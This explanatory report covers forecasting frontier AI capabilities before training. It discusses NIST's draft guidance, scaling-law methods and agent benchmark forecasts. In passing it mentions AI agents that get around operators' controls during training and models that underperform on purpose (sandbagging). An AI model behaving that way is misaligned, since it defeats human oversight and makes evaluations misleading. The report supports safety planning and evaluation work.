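# Forecasting a planned AI model's capabilities from proxy models, and acting on the uncertainty before release

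## What it means to forecast a model before it is built

Capability forecasting means estimating what an AI model will be able to do before or during its training. Developers do it partly for financial reasons, since a large training run ties up a lot of hardware, and partly for safety. Some abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided, require protections that should be ready when the model is. Developers can't test a planned model before it exists, so they rely on proxy models, which are other models whose measured capabilities serve as evidence about the planned one. The planned model will differ from its proxies, usually by being more capable. Most of the difficulty is in judging how much that difference matters and deciding what to do when the answer is unknown.

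### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Its developer begins with pretraining, which runs an enormous amount of text through a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The text is split into short pieces called tokens, and at each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP.

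Developers follow the progress of pretraining through the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token on text held back from training:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *N* is the number of held-out tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token, given the text before it. A lower loss is better. At a loss of 2, the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens (e² ≈ 7.4).

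Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In post-training, the developer turns this model into an assistant or an agent by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. The developer can then deploy the model in its own product, sell access through a programming interface, or publish the weights (the learned parameters) for anyone to download.

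Testing a model and choosing protections only after training ends is simpler than forecasting, but it risks theft of the weights before those protections are in place. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without the safeguards that the developer runs around it. In its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises developers whose models depend on secrecy for safety to build them only once the risk of theft is low enough, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. To follow this advice, a developer needs some idea of whether a model will need secrecy before building it.

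Safeguards against misuse take time too. A developer that wants a filter to block questions about pathogens has to build it, have a red team (people whose job is to attack it) test it, fix the weaknesses they find and test again, which can take months. Existing safeguards are often brittle. NIST notes that models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply once someone rephrases them. The agency therefore wants developers to plan the research their safeguards will need, along with resources and timelines.

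A model can also cause harm before release without being stolen. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that three US agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls.

### What the forecast is about

Loss is easy to measure, but it doesn't tell a developer whether a model will write working malware. Evaluators test for such abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that produces a number, such as the share of tasks solved. A benchmark score is still only indirect evidence of what a model can do in practice. NIST warns that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on another that looks related, and that a benchmark that takes few resources to run can suggest a danger that more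 realistic tests do not confirm.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. They can rewrite the prompts, fine-tune the model, allow it more computation per answer, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a job in steps. NIST recommends using these methods as fully as possible and then allowing for any gap between the evaluators' effort and the effort a determined attacker could make. A forecast that a model will score 40% is therefore incomplete unless it also states how much elicitation the evaluators will have done.

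The number matters because of where it falls relative to a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, proposed definitions in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment written in their own names on NIST's first draft, which has the same title. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm, and reserve "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since harm is what everyone cares about, but think evaluators can check capability thresholds more reliably. They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to set the capability thresholds,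 and then proceed only if the model lacks the capability of concern or adequate safeguards are in place.

Once a developer has a capability threshold, it can narrow the forecasting question to whether the planned model will reach that threshold under strong elicitation.

### Practice 1.1

The same NIST guidance, AI 800-1, gives the most explicit official account of how to answer that question before training. It is voluntary and covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST responsible for such work, wrote its two public drafts.

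In the second draft, of January 2025, the forecast is Practice 1.1, the first step under the first objective. NIST asks developers to survey evidence from "deployed models with similar capabilities", which it calls proxy models, starting with those that many people have used and studied. Developers should also consider less similar proxies, since a risk that already appears in a weaker model deserves priority when they measure the stronger one. Besides benchmark results, they should gather evidence on how common misuse of the proxy has been, how useful it is for harmful or dual-use work in the real world, and how well its safeguards have held. They should also consider factors beyond the models' own characteristics, such as the resources available for building the new one.

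Next the developer judges how uncertain the estimate is. NIST names three grounds for that judgement:

- how the proxy differs from the planned model;
- how those differences should affect capabilities;
- how reliable and complete the proxy's evaluations are.

The first two concern the step from one model to another. The third concerns the proxy itself, because if nobody tested it properly, even a planned model identical to it would be hard to forecast. Outside experts may help, and NIST suggests that developers might let them run open-ended experiments on intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

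According to NIST, if the forecast is uncertain and the range of possible outcomes includes one in which the model needs stronger mitigations than those planned, the developer should "consider" measuring capabilities more often during development and "consider" expanding the planned mitigations. A wide range of harmless outcomes triggers neither response. NIST does not specify how wide a range counts as uncertain, how probable the bad outcome must be, or how often the developer should measure capabilities. A developer could also satisfy the wording by considering both responses and adopting neither.

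Later safety steps still depend on the forecast. Under Practice 1.2, developers use the capabilities they anticipate to write threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model and through what chain of tasks. They then assess the risk of each profile under Practice 1.3 and match mitigations to capabilities under Practice 2.1. If the forecast misses a capability, the threat profiles and safeguards may also omit it until testing during or after training reveals it.

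More data, compute or parameters often improve a model, but NIST treats these quantities as rough guides whose relation to any particular capability or risk is uncertain.

### How the advice changed between drafts

In the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the corresponding passage is Practice 1.3. Both versions recommend finding comparable models, estimating the planned model's capabilities from them, and judging the uncertainty by how much they differ from the planned model and by the quality of the evaluations. The other details changed considerably.

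| | July 2024, Practice 1.3 | January 2025, Practice 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the sequence | After threat profiles and their impact | Before threat profiles, which build on it |
| Models to compare | Similar models with capabilities of concern already measured | Deployed models with similar capabilities, plus less similar ones |
| Condition for acting | Forecast is uncertain and the model may pose significant risk | Forecast is uncertain and the model may need increased mitigations |
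| Response to consider | Rely less on forecasting, for example by measuring periodically | Measure more often and expand planned mitigations |
| Records | Estimates made beforehand and measurements made afterwards | Proxies used, relevant capabilities, expected difference from the planned model |

The important change is in the response to a poor forecast. In 2024 NIST advised developers to make up for one by measuring capabilities during development. That is sensible, but measurement can only show that a model has already crossed a threshold. If the safeguards for that level are not ready, the developer then has to stop and build them or carry on without them. The 2025 wording adds preparation for the bad outcome before anyone knows whether it will happen.

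The change in the records looks like a step backwards. Under the first draft, a developer would have recorded its forecast alongside the later measurement, so readers could have seen how accurate its forecasts were. Practice 1.1 no longer includes that pairing. In the new Practice 1.3, NIST asks for a similar comparison, between past risk predictions and actual impact for proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible". But actual impact depends on attackers and defenses as well as on the model, so it is a much less reliable check on a capability forecast than a test score.

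### What commenters made of the first draft

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) praised the idea of estimating a model's capabilities before development as a way to anticipate harms early. Others doubted how much anyone could learn from such an estimate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, was the most doubtful. Its *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) asked for more candor about the uncertainty in assessing capabilities, above all in predicting future models from current ones. MIRI expected such assessments to be often inconclusive and sometimes too uncertain to guide action. NIST had pointed out that a cheap benchmark can make a model look more dangerous than it is. MIRI answered that an easy test with poor elicitation can also make a model seem to lack abilities it has. For example, a model that fails on one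 class of software vulnerability may still exploit another, especially if an attacker supplies the right documentation.

MIRI concluded that this uncertainty "often calls for greater caution". For powerful models, this could mean no wide release, or release only in a form that the developer can reverse, through a programming interface rather than as downloadable weights. MIRI's default is stricter than NIST's. Under Practice 1.1, an uncertain forecast prompts a developer to consider doing more, whereas MIRI thinks it may be reason enough not to release a sufficiently powerful model widely. MIRI also wanted developers to keep a track record of their capability predictions and their accuracy, which makes the second draft's thinner records even stranger.

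Schuett and colleagues were less pessimistic. They wanted the old Practice 1.3 to add that developers should validate their capability estimates through threat modeling, monitoring after deployment, and human uplift studies, which are experiments on how much better people do at a task with the model's help. They warn that a model might score well on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction because it has memorized the test questions, and a forecast based on that score would contain the same error. But monitoring and uplift studies need a working model, so before training, a developer can apply them only to the proxies.

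The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* that "affordances" such as access to external tools are material to what a system can do. IAPS therefore suggests that NIST consider assessing capabilities both in absolute terms and given particular scaffolding and tools. In the second draft, NIST discusses scaffolding in the context of testing, but Practice 1.1 doesn't mention the tools a planned model will have, so a forecaster who followed it exactly could leave them out.

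It is hard to tell how much these comments influenced NIST. The agency credited more than 70 experts with useful feedback when it announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The announcement's list of key updates covers new appendices, open models and the supply chain, but not the rewritten forecasting practice.

### Where the document stands

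NIST appears neither to have finished AI 800-1 nor to have formally abandoned it. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the draft's status from that date as "processing consultation". NIST still had both versions on its list of current drafts on 2 March 2026. This is weak evidence that work continues, because the list also includes drafts from as far back as 2019, and the 2024 version of AI 800-1 remains on it even though the 2025 version was meant to improve on it. No final version, replacement or withdrawal has come to light since.

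The drafts rest partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the incident practices. In January 2026 the center published a draft numbered AI 800-2, but it covers a narrower subject, running and reporting benchmark tests on language models, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Practice 1.1 is best read as a careful, non-binding statement of method.

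### Two meanings of "proxy model"

NIST defines a proxy model as a deployed model with capabilities similar to those of the planned one. Researchers who study scaling laws (fitted curves that relate loss or task performance to compute, model size or data) use the term for a small model trained with the same kind of architecture, data and procedure as the planned model, but with a fraction of the compute. A series of such models at increasing compute is called a model ladder. Most of them would not meet NIST's definition, because a model trained with a thousandth of the planned compute will rarely have similar capabilities and nobody will have deployed it. At best, they would count among the less similar models that NIST also advises looking at.

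"Proxy model" here means either a deployed model or a small model that the developer builds itself. A deployed model has a history of real users, real misuse and safeguards that held or failed. However, its recipe may differ from the planned model's in many ways at once, and the developer may not know how if a competitor built it. The developer knows the recipe of its own small model exactly and can hold it fixed, so the main thing left to vary is scale. But the small model has no record of real use, and it may score zero on the tasks that matter.

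## Estimating from models that already exist

The cheapest way to forecast a planned model's capabilities is to estimate them from existing models, which requires no new training. In the simplest version, NIST's Practice 1.1, a developer starts with the models most similar to the planned one, usually its own latest release and its competitors'. Most of the guesswork is in estimating how far the planned model will exceed them. For example, if the current model can explain a published software exploit but can't adapt it to a new target, someone has to judge whether the next model will be able to, and NIST offers no formula for that.

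### Comparing a model with its predecessors

Developers make a similar comparison once a new model exists. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of common practice among its member AI companies, calls this a relative capability assessment. Evaluators compare the new model's benchmark results with those of models they have already assessed, and infer its relative risk. The comparison can justify treating the risk as acceptable if the new model is less capable than one the developer judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe and will get similar safeguards.

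The estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tests that correlate with broader ability, so that evaluators can infer something about dangerous domains without testing them exhaustively. The tests should also be hard enough to distinguish good models from better ones, because a real gain won't show once all the leading models score near 100%. The Forum's examples include LAB-Bench, for practical biology research, and general knowledge tests such as MMLU and GPQA. Evaluators should prompt both models in the same way and check that the test questions haven't leaked into the training data. They also need to know whether a low score reflects inability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

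How much a gain matters depends on how close the model is to a capability threshold. A modest improvement may need no deeper assessment if the model is so far from the threshold that even a large measurement error wouldn't put it near, but a few points on a benchmark could be meaningful progress toward danger when the model is already close. Many developers may therefore decide in advance that a certain gain, or a certain length of time, triggers a fuller assessment no matter how far from the threshold the model seems to be. Comparing test scores can miss a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, so a model that gains one may need expert review even if it scores lower than its predecessor on the usual tests.

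This method has two limits when used for forecasting. The planned model has no scores yet, so the developer has to predict them before making the comparison. The comparison can also only clear a model that is no more capable than its predecessors. That is why the Forum finds it usually sufficient for models below the frontier, but a planned frontier model is normally meant to be more capable than every earlier model. The developer can use existing models as a starting point but still has to estimate how much more capable the planned model will be.

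### From benchmark scores to capability factors

One way to get that estimate is to fit a curve through existing models. For a single model family, meaning a series that one developer trained by a similar recipe at several sizes, researchers have used

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx w_f \log C_m + b_f$$

Here *Eₘ* is model *m*'s error rate on some task, *Cₘ* is its training compute, and *w_f* and *b_f* are numbers fitted to family *f*. The function σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and its inverse, σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1−p)), is the logit.

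A family typically has only three to five models, which is very little data for fitting a curve. Pooling families doesn't solve this by itself, because the same amount of training compute produces very different levels of ability in different families. In the data from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the small model Phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU after about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training. The largest BLOOM model used 17 times as much compute and scored 31%, on a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%.

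Ruan and colleagues got around this by putting a layer of general abilities between compute and the task. They gathered the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores along which the models differ most. If *Bₘ* is a model's list of benchmark results, its capability factors are

$$S_m = \gamma B_m$$

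where γ holds the weights. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one alone for nearly 80%. That dominant factor, PC-1, is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. Of the other two, one leans on mathematics and coding together and the other mainly on programming.

Within each family, the factors rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

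The slope θ_f and starting level ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. For PC-1, the fit was close, with an R² above 0.9 in each family the researchers could compare. R² is the share of variation that a fitted line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The fit was looser for the other two factors.

A sigmoid then maps the factors to the new task:

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

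The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, so all the models help to estimate them. Ruan and colleagues allowed the scale *h* to vary between 0.8 and 1, and the fitted value was 1 in most experiments. When *h* is 1, substituting the line for *Sₘ* gives back the single-family formula, with *w_f* = β⊤θ_f and *b_f* = β⊤ν_f + α. A forecaster can use the same algebra to express any model's ability as the compute that a reference family, such as Meta's Llama 2, would have needed to match it.

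Ruan and colleagues tested how well this extrapolates by fitting the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicting the performance of the other 30. The test included tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier researchers had seen ability appear abruptly as models grew. The capability factors predicted the stronger models' performance well, and much better than compute or parameter count did. One task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, didn't follow the predicted curve closely, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks tests anything like it.

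The result closest to a safety forecast concerned agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. Coding ability contributed heavily to the predictions. But the top tenth was only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

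They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models released by September, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions mostly held up, though those for school mathematics problems with plain prompting were somewhat off. This is a stronger test than most forecasting methods get. It shows that a model's scores on standard benchmarks can predict its scores on other tasks, but it isn't a forecast of an unbuilt model, because the new models had to exist before their benchmark scores could be used as inputs.

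A planned model has no such scores before training. The developer has to estimate *Sₘ* from planned compute, using the slope and starting level of its own earlier models, so the forecast won't include any improvement in the developer's training recipe.

Missing scores can also be a problem. Ruan and colleagues lacked under 5% of the benchmark scores in their tables. In the larger collection behind *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), 76.7% are missing, and some benchmarks have scores for only two models, too few to fit a separate curve for each of those benchmarks. That paper's method fills in a model's missing scores from its other scores, but the paper recommends the observational approach for predicting a model stronger than any in the table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers another way to connect old and new tests. It places models and benchmarks on one scale of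 ability and difficulty, which gives a longer history to extrapolate from.

A developer with a new test of some dangerous ability would need to run it on only a small set of existing models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models preserved most of the predictive accuracy they got from 47, while predictions from randomly chosen models were much less accurate.

### Forecasting the best agent at a given date

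Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, wanted to forecast a new model's capabilities without testing it first. They also wanted to predict how capable the best model would be at a given time, whereas Ruan and colleagues had fitted the average. Predicting the best model is more useful for safety because new dangers are most likely to appear in the leading models.

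They compared six methods. Each predicts a benchmark score from either training compute or release date, directly or through a general measure of ability. The two general measures were PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn those choices into a score for each model relative to the others on the site.

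The direct methods fit a sigmoid from the input *x* to the benchmark score *y*. The indirect ones fit a straight line to the general measure *z*, and then a sigmoid from there to the benchmark:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models. A model counted as frontier if no earlier model had beaten it or, when the input was compute, if no model trained with less compute had beaten it. They fitted the sigmoid to all the models because they assumed that general ability translates into benchmark scores in the same way for frontier models and other models.

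They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points, measured as the root mean square, which counts large misses heavily.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
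|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date through PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used release date through Elo for their actual forecasts because almost every leading model had an Elo rating and many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. Even the best method's error is large if a threshold is only a few points away. The test was also fairly easy, because some of the predicted periods were only two months long and few models in each period were on the frontier.

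Release date predicted the scores of leading models better than compute did because leading developers have added compute and improved their methods at a fairly steady pace, and the date reflects both. Release date is informative mainly about those leading models. When Pimpale and colleagues used a single measure to predict scores for all models, including those behind the leaders, predictions from compute missed by 10.2 points and predictions from release date missed by 14.6.

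The forecasts covered three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems that people have checked, Cybench of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench of research engineering tasks in machine learning. A low-elicitation forecast assumed a plain scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, capped at 50 messages and 2 million tokens. A high-elicitation forecast also drew on the best publicly reported results.

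| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Strong performance expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026, high elicitation (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026, high elicitation (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert baseline, around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

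The paper is slightly inconsistent about SWE-bench Verified, giving 55% and 85% in its list of contributions. The difference between the two levels of elicitation matters much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the plain scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. With weak elicitation, the forecast date for reaching 90% moves from March 2026 to January 2028. A developer that tests its proxies with a basic scaffold could therefore misjudge by almost two years when determined users will get the same performance, even if its forecast of the underlying model is perfect.

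There appears to be no published scoring of these forecasts against the January 2026 results. A fair one would have to treat the two SWE-bench forecasts differently. The 54% forecast applies to the plain scaffold with its limits on messages and tokens, so a score that a developer obtained with its own tuned setup can't show whether it was right. Such a score is relevant to the 87% forecast, although flaws in SWE-bench make results near the top of the scale hard to interpret. For now, the backtests are the main measured evidence of accuracy. They probably overstate it, because they mostly covered tests of knowledge and reasoning a few months ahead, while the forecasts concerned agents almost a year ahead.

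Pimpale and colleagues expected that if their forecasts were wrong, they would be too low. They had based nearly all of their fits on models that improved through more pretraining, just as developers were starting to train models that reason at length before answering. Apollo Research, the AI safety organization where some of the researchers worked, notes in its summary, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), that some of the researchers thought the estimates were too conservative for this reason.

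### The best score that compute can buy

A developer planning a training run usually knows its compute budget better than its release date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what such a budget can achieve after good post-training. Models with the same pretraining compute often end up with very different scores, because people post-train them in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated an upper boundary, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed:

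$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bz), \qquad z = \log_{10} C$$

The boundary starts near *y₀* and levels off at *y₀* + *L*. Because *b* can't be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary. The loss used to fit it penalizes predicting a point too low 49 times as heavily as predicting a point too high, which pushes the boundary up until only about 2% of models remain above it.

Their data covered about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated. For 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, they estimated attainable scores of 83% on IFEval (which tests instruction following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

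Zhang and colleagues tested whether a boundary fitted to existing models would hold for later ones. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even so, that range allows anywhere from none to 4% of new models to beat the boundary, and 4% is twice the intended rate. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

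They also checked each boundary only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of time, but it leaves out the case a frontier developer cares about most, a model with more compute than any of its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated some models themselves, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most tasks, the old boundaries still sat above the best of these models' scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

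Mathematics was the main exception, where the boundary kept rising, mostly among models with a lot of compute. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. The estimate for MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%.

The 94% estimate is hard to reconcile with the 54% estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 13 trillion tokens also uses about 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates come from different fits and aren't strictly comparable, but most likely the fit behind the 54% pooled old and new models, so the estimate was already out of date for new models when it appeared. A developer that relied on it would have badly underestimated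 its next model's performance.

It therefore matters whether dangerous abilities behave more like MMLU-Pro or more like mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any dangerous abilities. They found that models fresh from pretraining already come close to the boundary on knowledge tests but fall well short of it on mathematics and instruction-following, so post-training accounts for much more of the final score on those two. Writing working exploits presumably resembles mathematics in this respect, since it involves long reasoning and a result that a computer can check. If so, the boundary for it may move as well.

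### New recipes and missing compute figures

All of these methods assume that the planned model will follow the same pattern as earlier models. Ruan and colleagues' data show how a new training recipe can break that assumption. The Phi models, trained partly on text generated by other models, were far more capable than their compute suggested, and they benefited from step-by-step reasoning earlier than other families did. A forecast that applied another family's slope and starting level to Phi's compute would have been too low. Part of the gap exists because the compute figures leave out the compute used to generate that text.

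Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. If a new kind of recipe raises what a given amount of compute can achieve, too many models from the next period will land above the boundary, which the forecaster can then refit. That correction comes too late for a developer whose planned model is the first to use the recipe. The 98% figure also describes thousands of models, most of them other people's modifications of published ones, so it isn't a 98% prediction interval for one model from a leading laboratory, whose models are more likely than most to land in the top 2%.

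A developer can at least test its forecasting method on its own latest release by leaving that model out of the data, forecasting its score from the information available before training, and comparing the forecast with the measured score. Each generation provides only one such test, but if a model scored well above its forecast, that is a good reason to raise the forecast for the next model.

Missing compute figures are mainly a problem for outside forecasters. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead of compute because most frontier developers no longer publish how much they use for training. Release dates work for predicting how capable the world's best agent will be next January, but they can't distinguish a planned model with twice the usual compute from one with ten times the usual compute if both are due in the same month. Even published figures usually cover only pretraining,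 so they become less informative as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

A developer knows its own figures exactly and can include post-training in them. But it has too few models built with its current recipe to fit a curve, and it can get more by training small ones.

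## Extrapolating from a series of small training runs

With a model ladder, a developer can extend the trend from its small runs to the planned model's compute. Benchmark scores often show little trend, because the small models answer so few hard questions correctly. Loss improves steadily even in models too small to do the task, so forecasters usually predict the planned model's loss from its compute first, then predict its accuracy from that loss.

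### From compute to loss

The first step fits this scaling law to the ladder:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

*L* is the loss of a model trained with *C* FLOP. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. It is above zero because people can continue most sentences in more than one way, so even a perfect predictor often could not predict the next token with certainty. *A·C⁻ᵃ* is the reducible loss. *A* sets its size, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it shrinks, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10⁻ᵃ.

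Compute doesn't determine the loss by itself. A developer can spend the same FLOP on a large model that reads little text or on a small model that reads a lot. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, therefore used a law with separate terms for the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A_1}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_2}{D^{\beta}}$$

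If the developer always splits its compute (roughly 6*ND*) between *N* and *D* to minimize the loss, both terms shrink in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and the longer law reduces to the simple one. A forecaster should therefore use the simple law only when the small runs split their compute by the same rule as the planned run. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, which comes close to minimizing the loss for a given compute budget. Developers often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. One of the models that Bhagia and colleagues forecast was trained on about 380 tokens per parameter.

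In an invented example of the first step, a developer plans a model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and wants to know how well the model will do on a benchmark of some dangerous skill. It has trained three proxies, together using about 1% of the planned compute.

| Training compute | Loss | Reducible loss if *E* = 1.7 | Reducible loss if *E* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.70 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
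| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.19 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (forecast) | 1.94 or 1.90 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

With *E* = 1.7, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.7, so *a* is about 0.155. The planned model is two tenfold steps above the largest proxy. Its reducible loss should be 0.49 × 0.7² ≈ 0.24, which makes its total loss 1.94.

Three measurements are just enough to determine the three unknowns, and the exact solution for these losses is *E* = 1.7. But the solution is sensitive to small changes in the losses. If the middle proxy's loss had been 2.41 instead of 2.40, *E* would have been about 1.5. The reducible loss would then start higher but shrink more slowly, to about 0.76 times its previous value with each tenfold increase, and the forecast would be about 1.90. A difference of 0.01 could easily come from chance in training, so the developer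 can't rule out either value of *E*.

Dropping the irreducible loss *E* leaves a simpler, two-parameter fit, but according to *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, such a fit predicts too low a loss at very large compute. On the invented proxies, it would predict a loss of about 1.78.

### From loss to accuracy

For the second step, the forecaster fits a sigmoid:

$$\text{accuracy}(L) = b + \frac{h}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

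Here *b* is the score a model would get by guessing, and *b* + *h* is the highest score any model could reach. *L₀* is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. In the invented example, guessing scores nothing, a perfect model scores 100%, *k* is 10 and *L₀* is 2.0:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{10(L - 2.0)}}$$

The three proxies then score about 0.1%, 2% and 13%. The planned model should score 65% if its loss is 1.94 and 73% if its loss is 1.90. The uncertainty of 0.01 in one proxy's loss therefore leads to an uncertainty of eight percentage points in the planned model's accuracy.

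The steepness of the sigmoid causes this. On the logit scale the curve is a straight line, and every fall of 0.01 in the loss raises the logit by 0.1. Near the middle of the curve, that adds about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. At the bottom it adds almost nothing, so the first tenfold increase in compute raises the proxies' accuracy by less than two points, even though it lowers the loss the most.

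The developer's proxies also cover only the bottom of the curve, never scoring above 13%. The example treats *k* and *L₀* as known, but a real forecaster would have to estimate them from those proxies, which adds uncertainty beyond the eight points. More data help with this. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their sigmoids to about 1,400 checkpoints from their small training runs, including many saved partway through. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to prevent bad fits on tasks where their small models did poorly.

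Forecasters must also choose which loss to use. The loss on general text is the simplest, but Bhagia and colleagues mostly used task loss. They gave the model a benchmark question followed by the correct answer and measured how low a probability the model assigned to that answer, per byte of text. On a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can take the option with the lowest task loss as the model's answer, so task loss and accuracy are closely related. They have no such simple connection on a task like writing a program, which has many correct answers.

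### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2023, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the company fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate and extrapolated it from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but results on some individual problems didn't improve consistently with scale.

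In 2024 Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3. It predicted the loss on the correct answers from training compute, then used a sigmoid to convert that loss into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues point out that Meta did this for a single benchmark, the science test ARC-Challenge, and that earlier forecasts of this kind had used at least 5% of the target model's compute.

Their own ladder used less compute and covered eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute used to train the two target models. The targets were versions of the open model OLMo 2. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, using roughly 80 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder. The other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens, using roughly 200 times as much.

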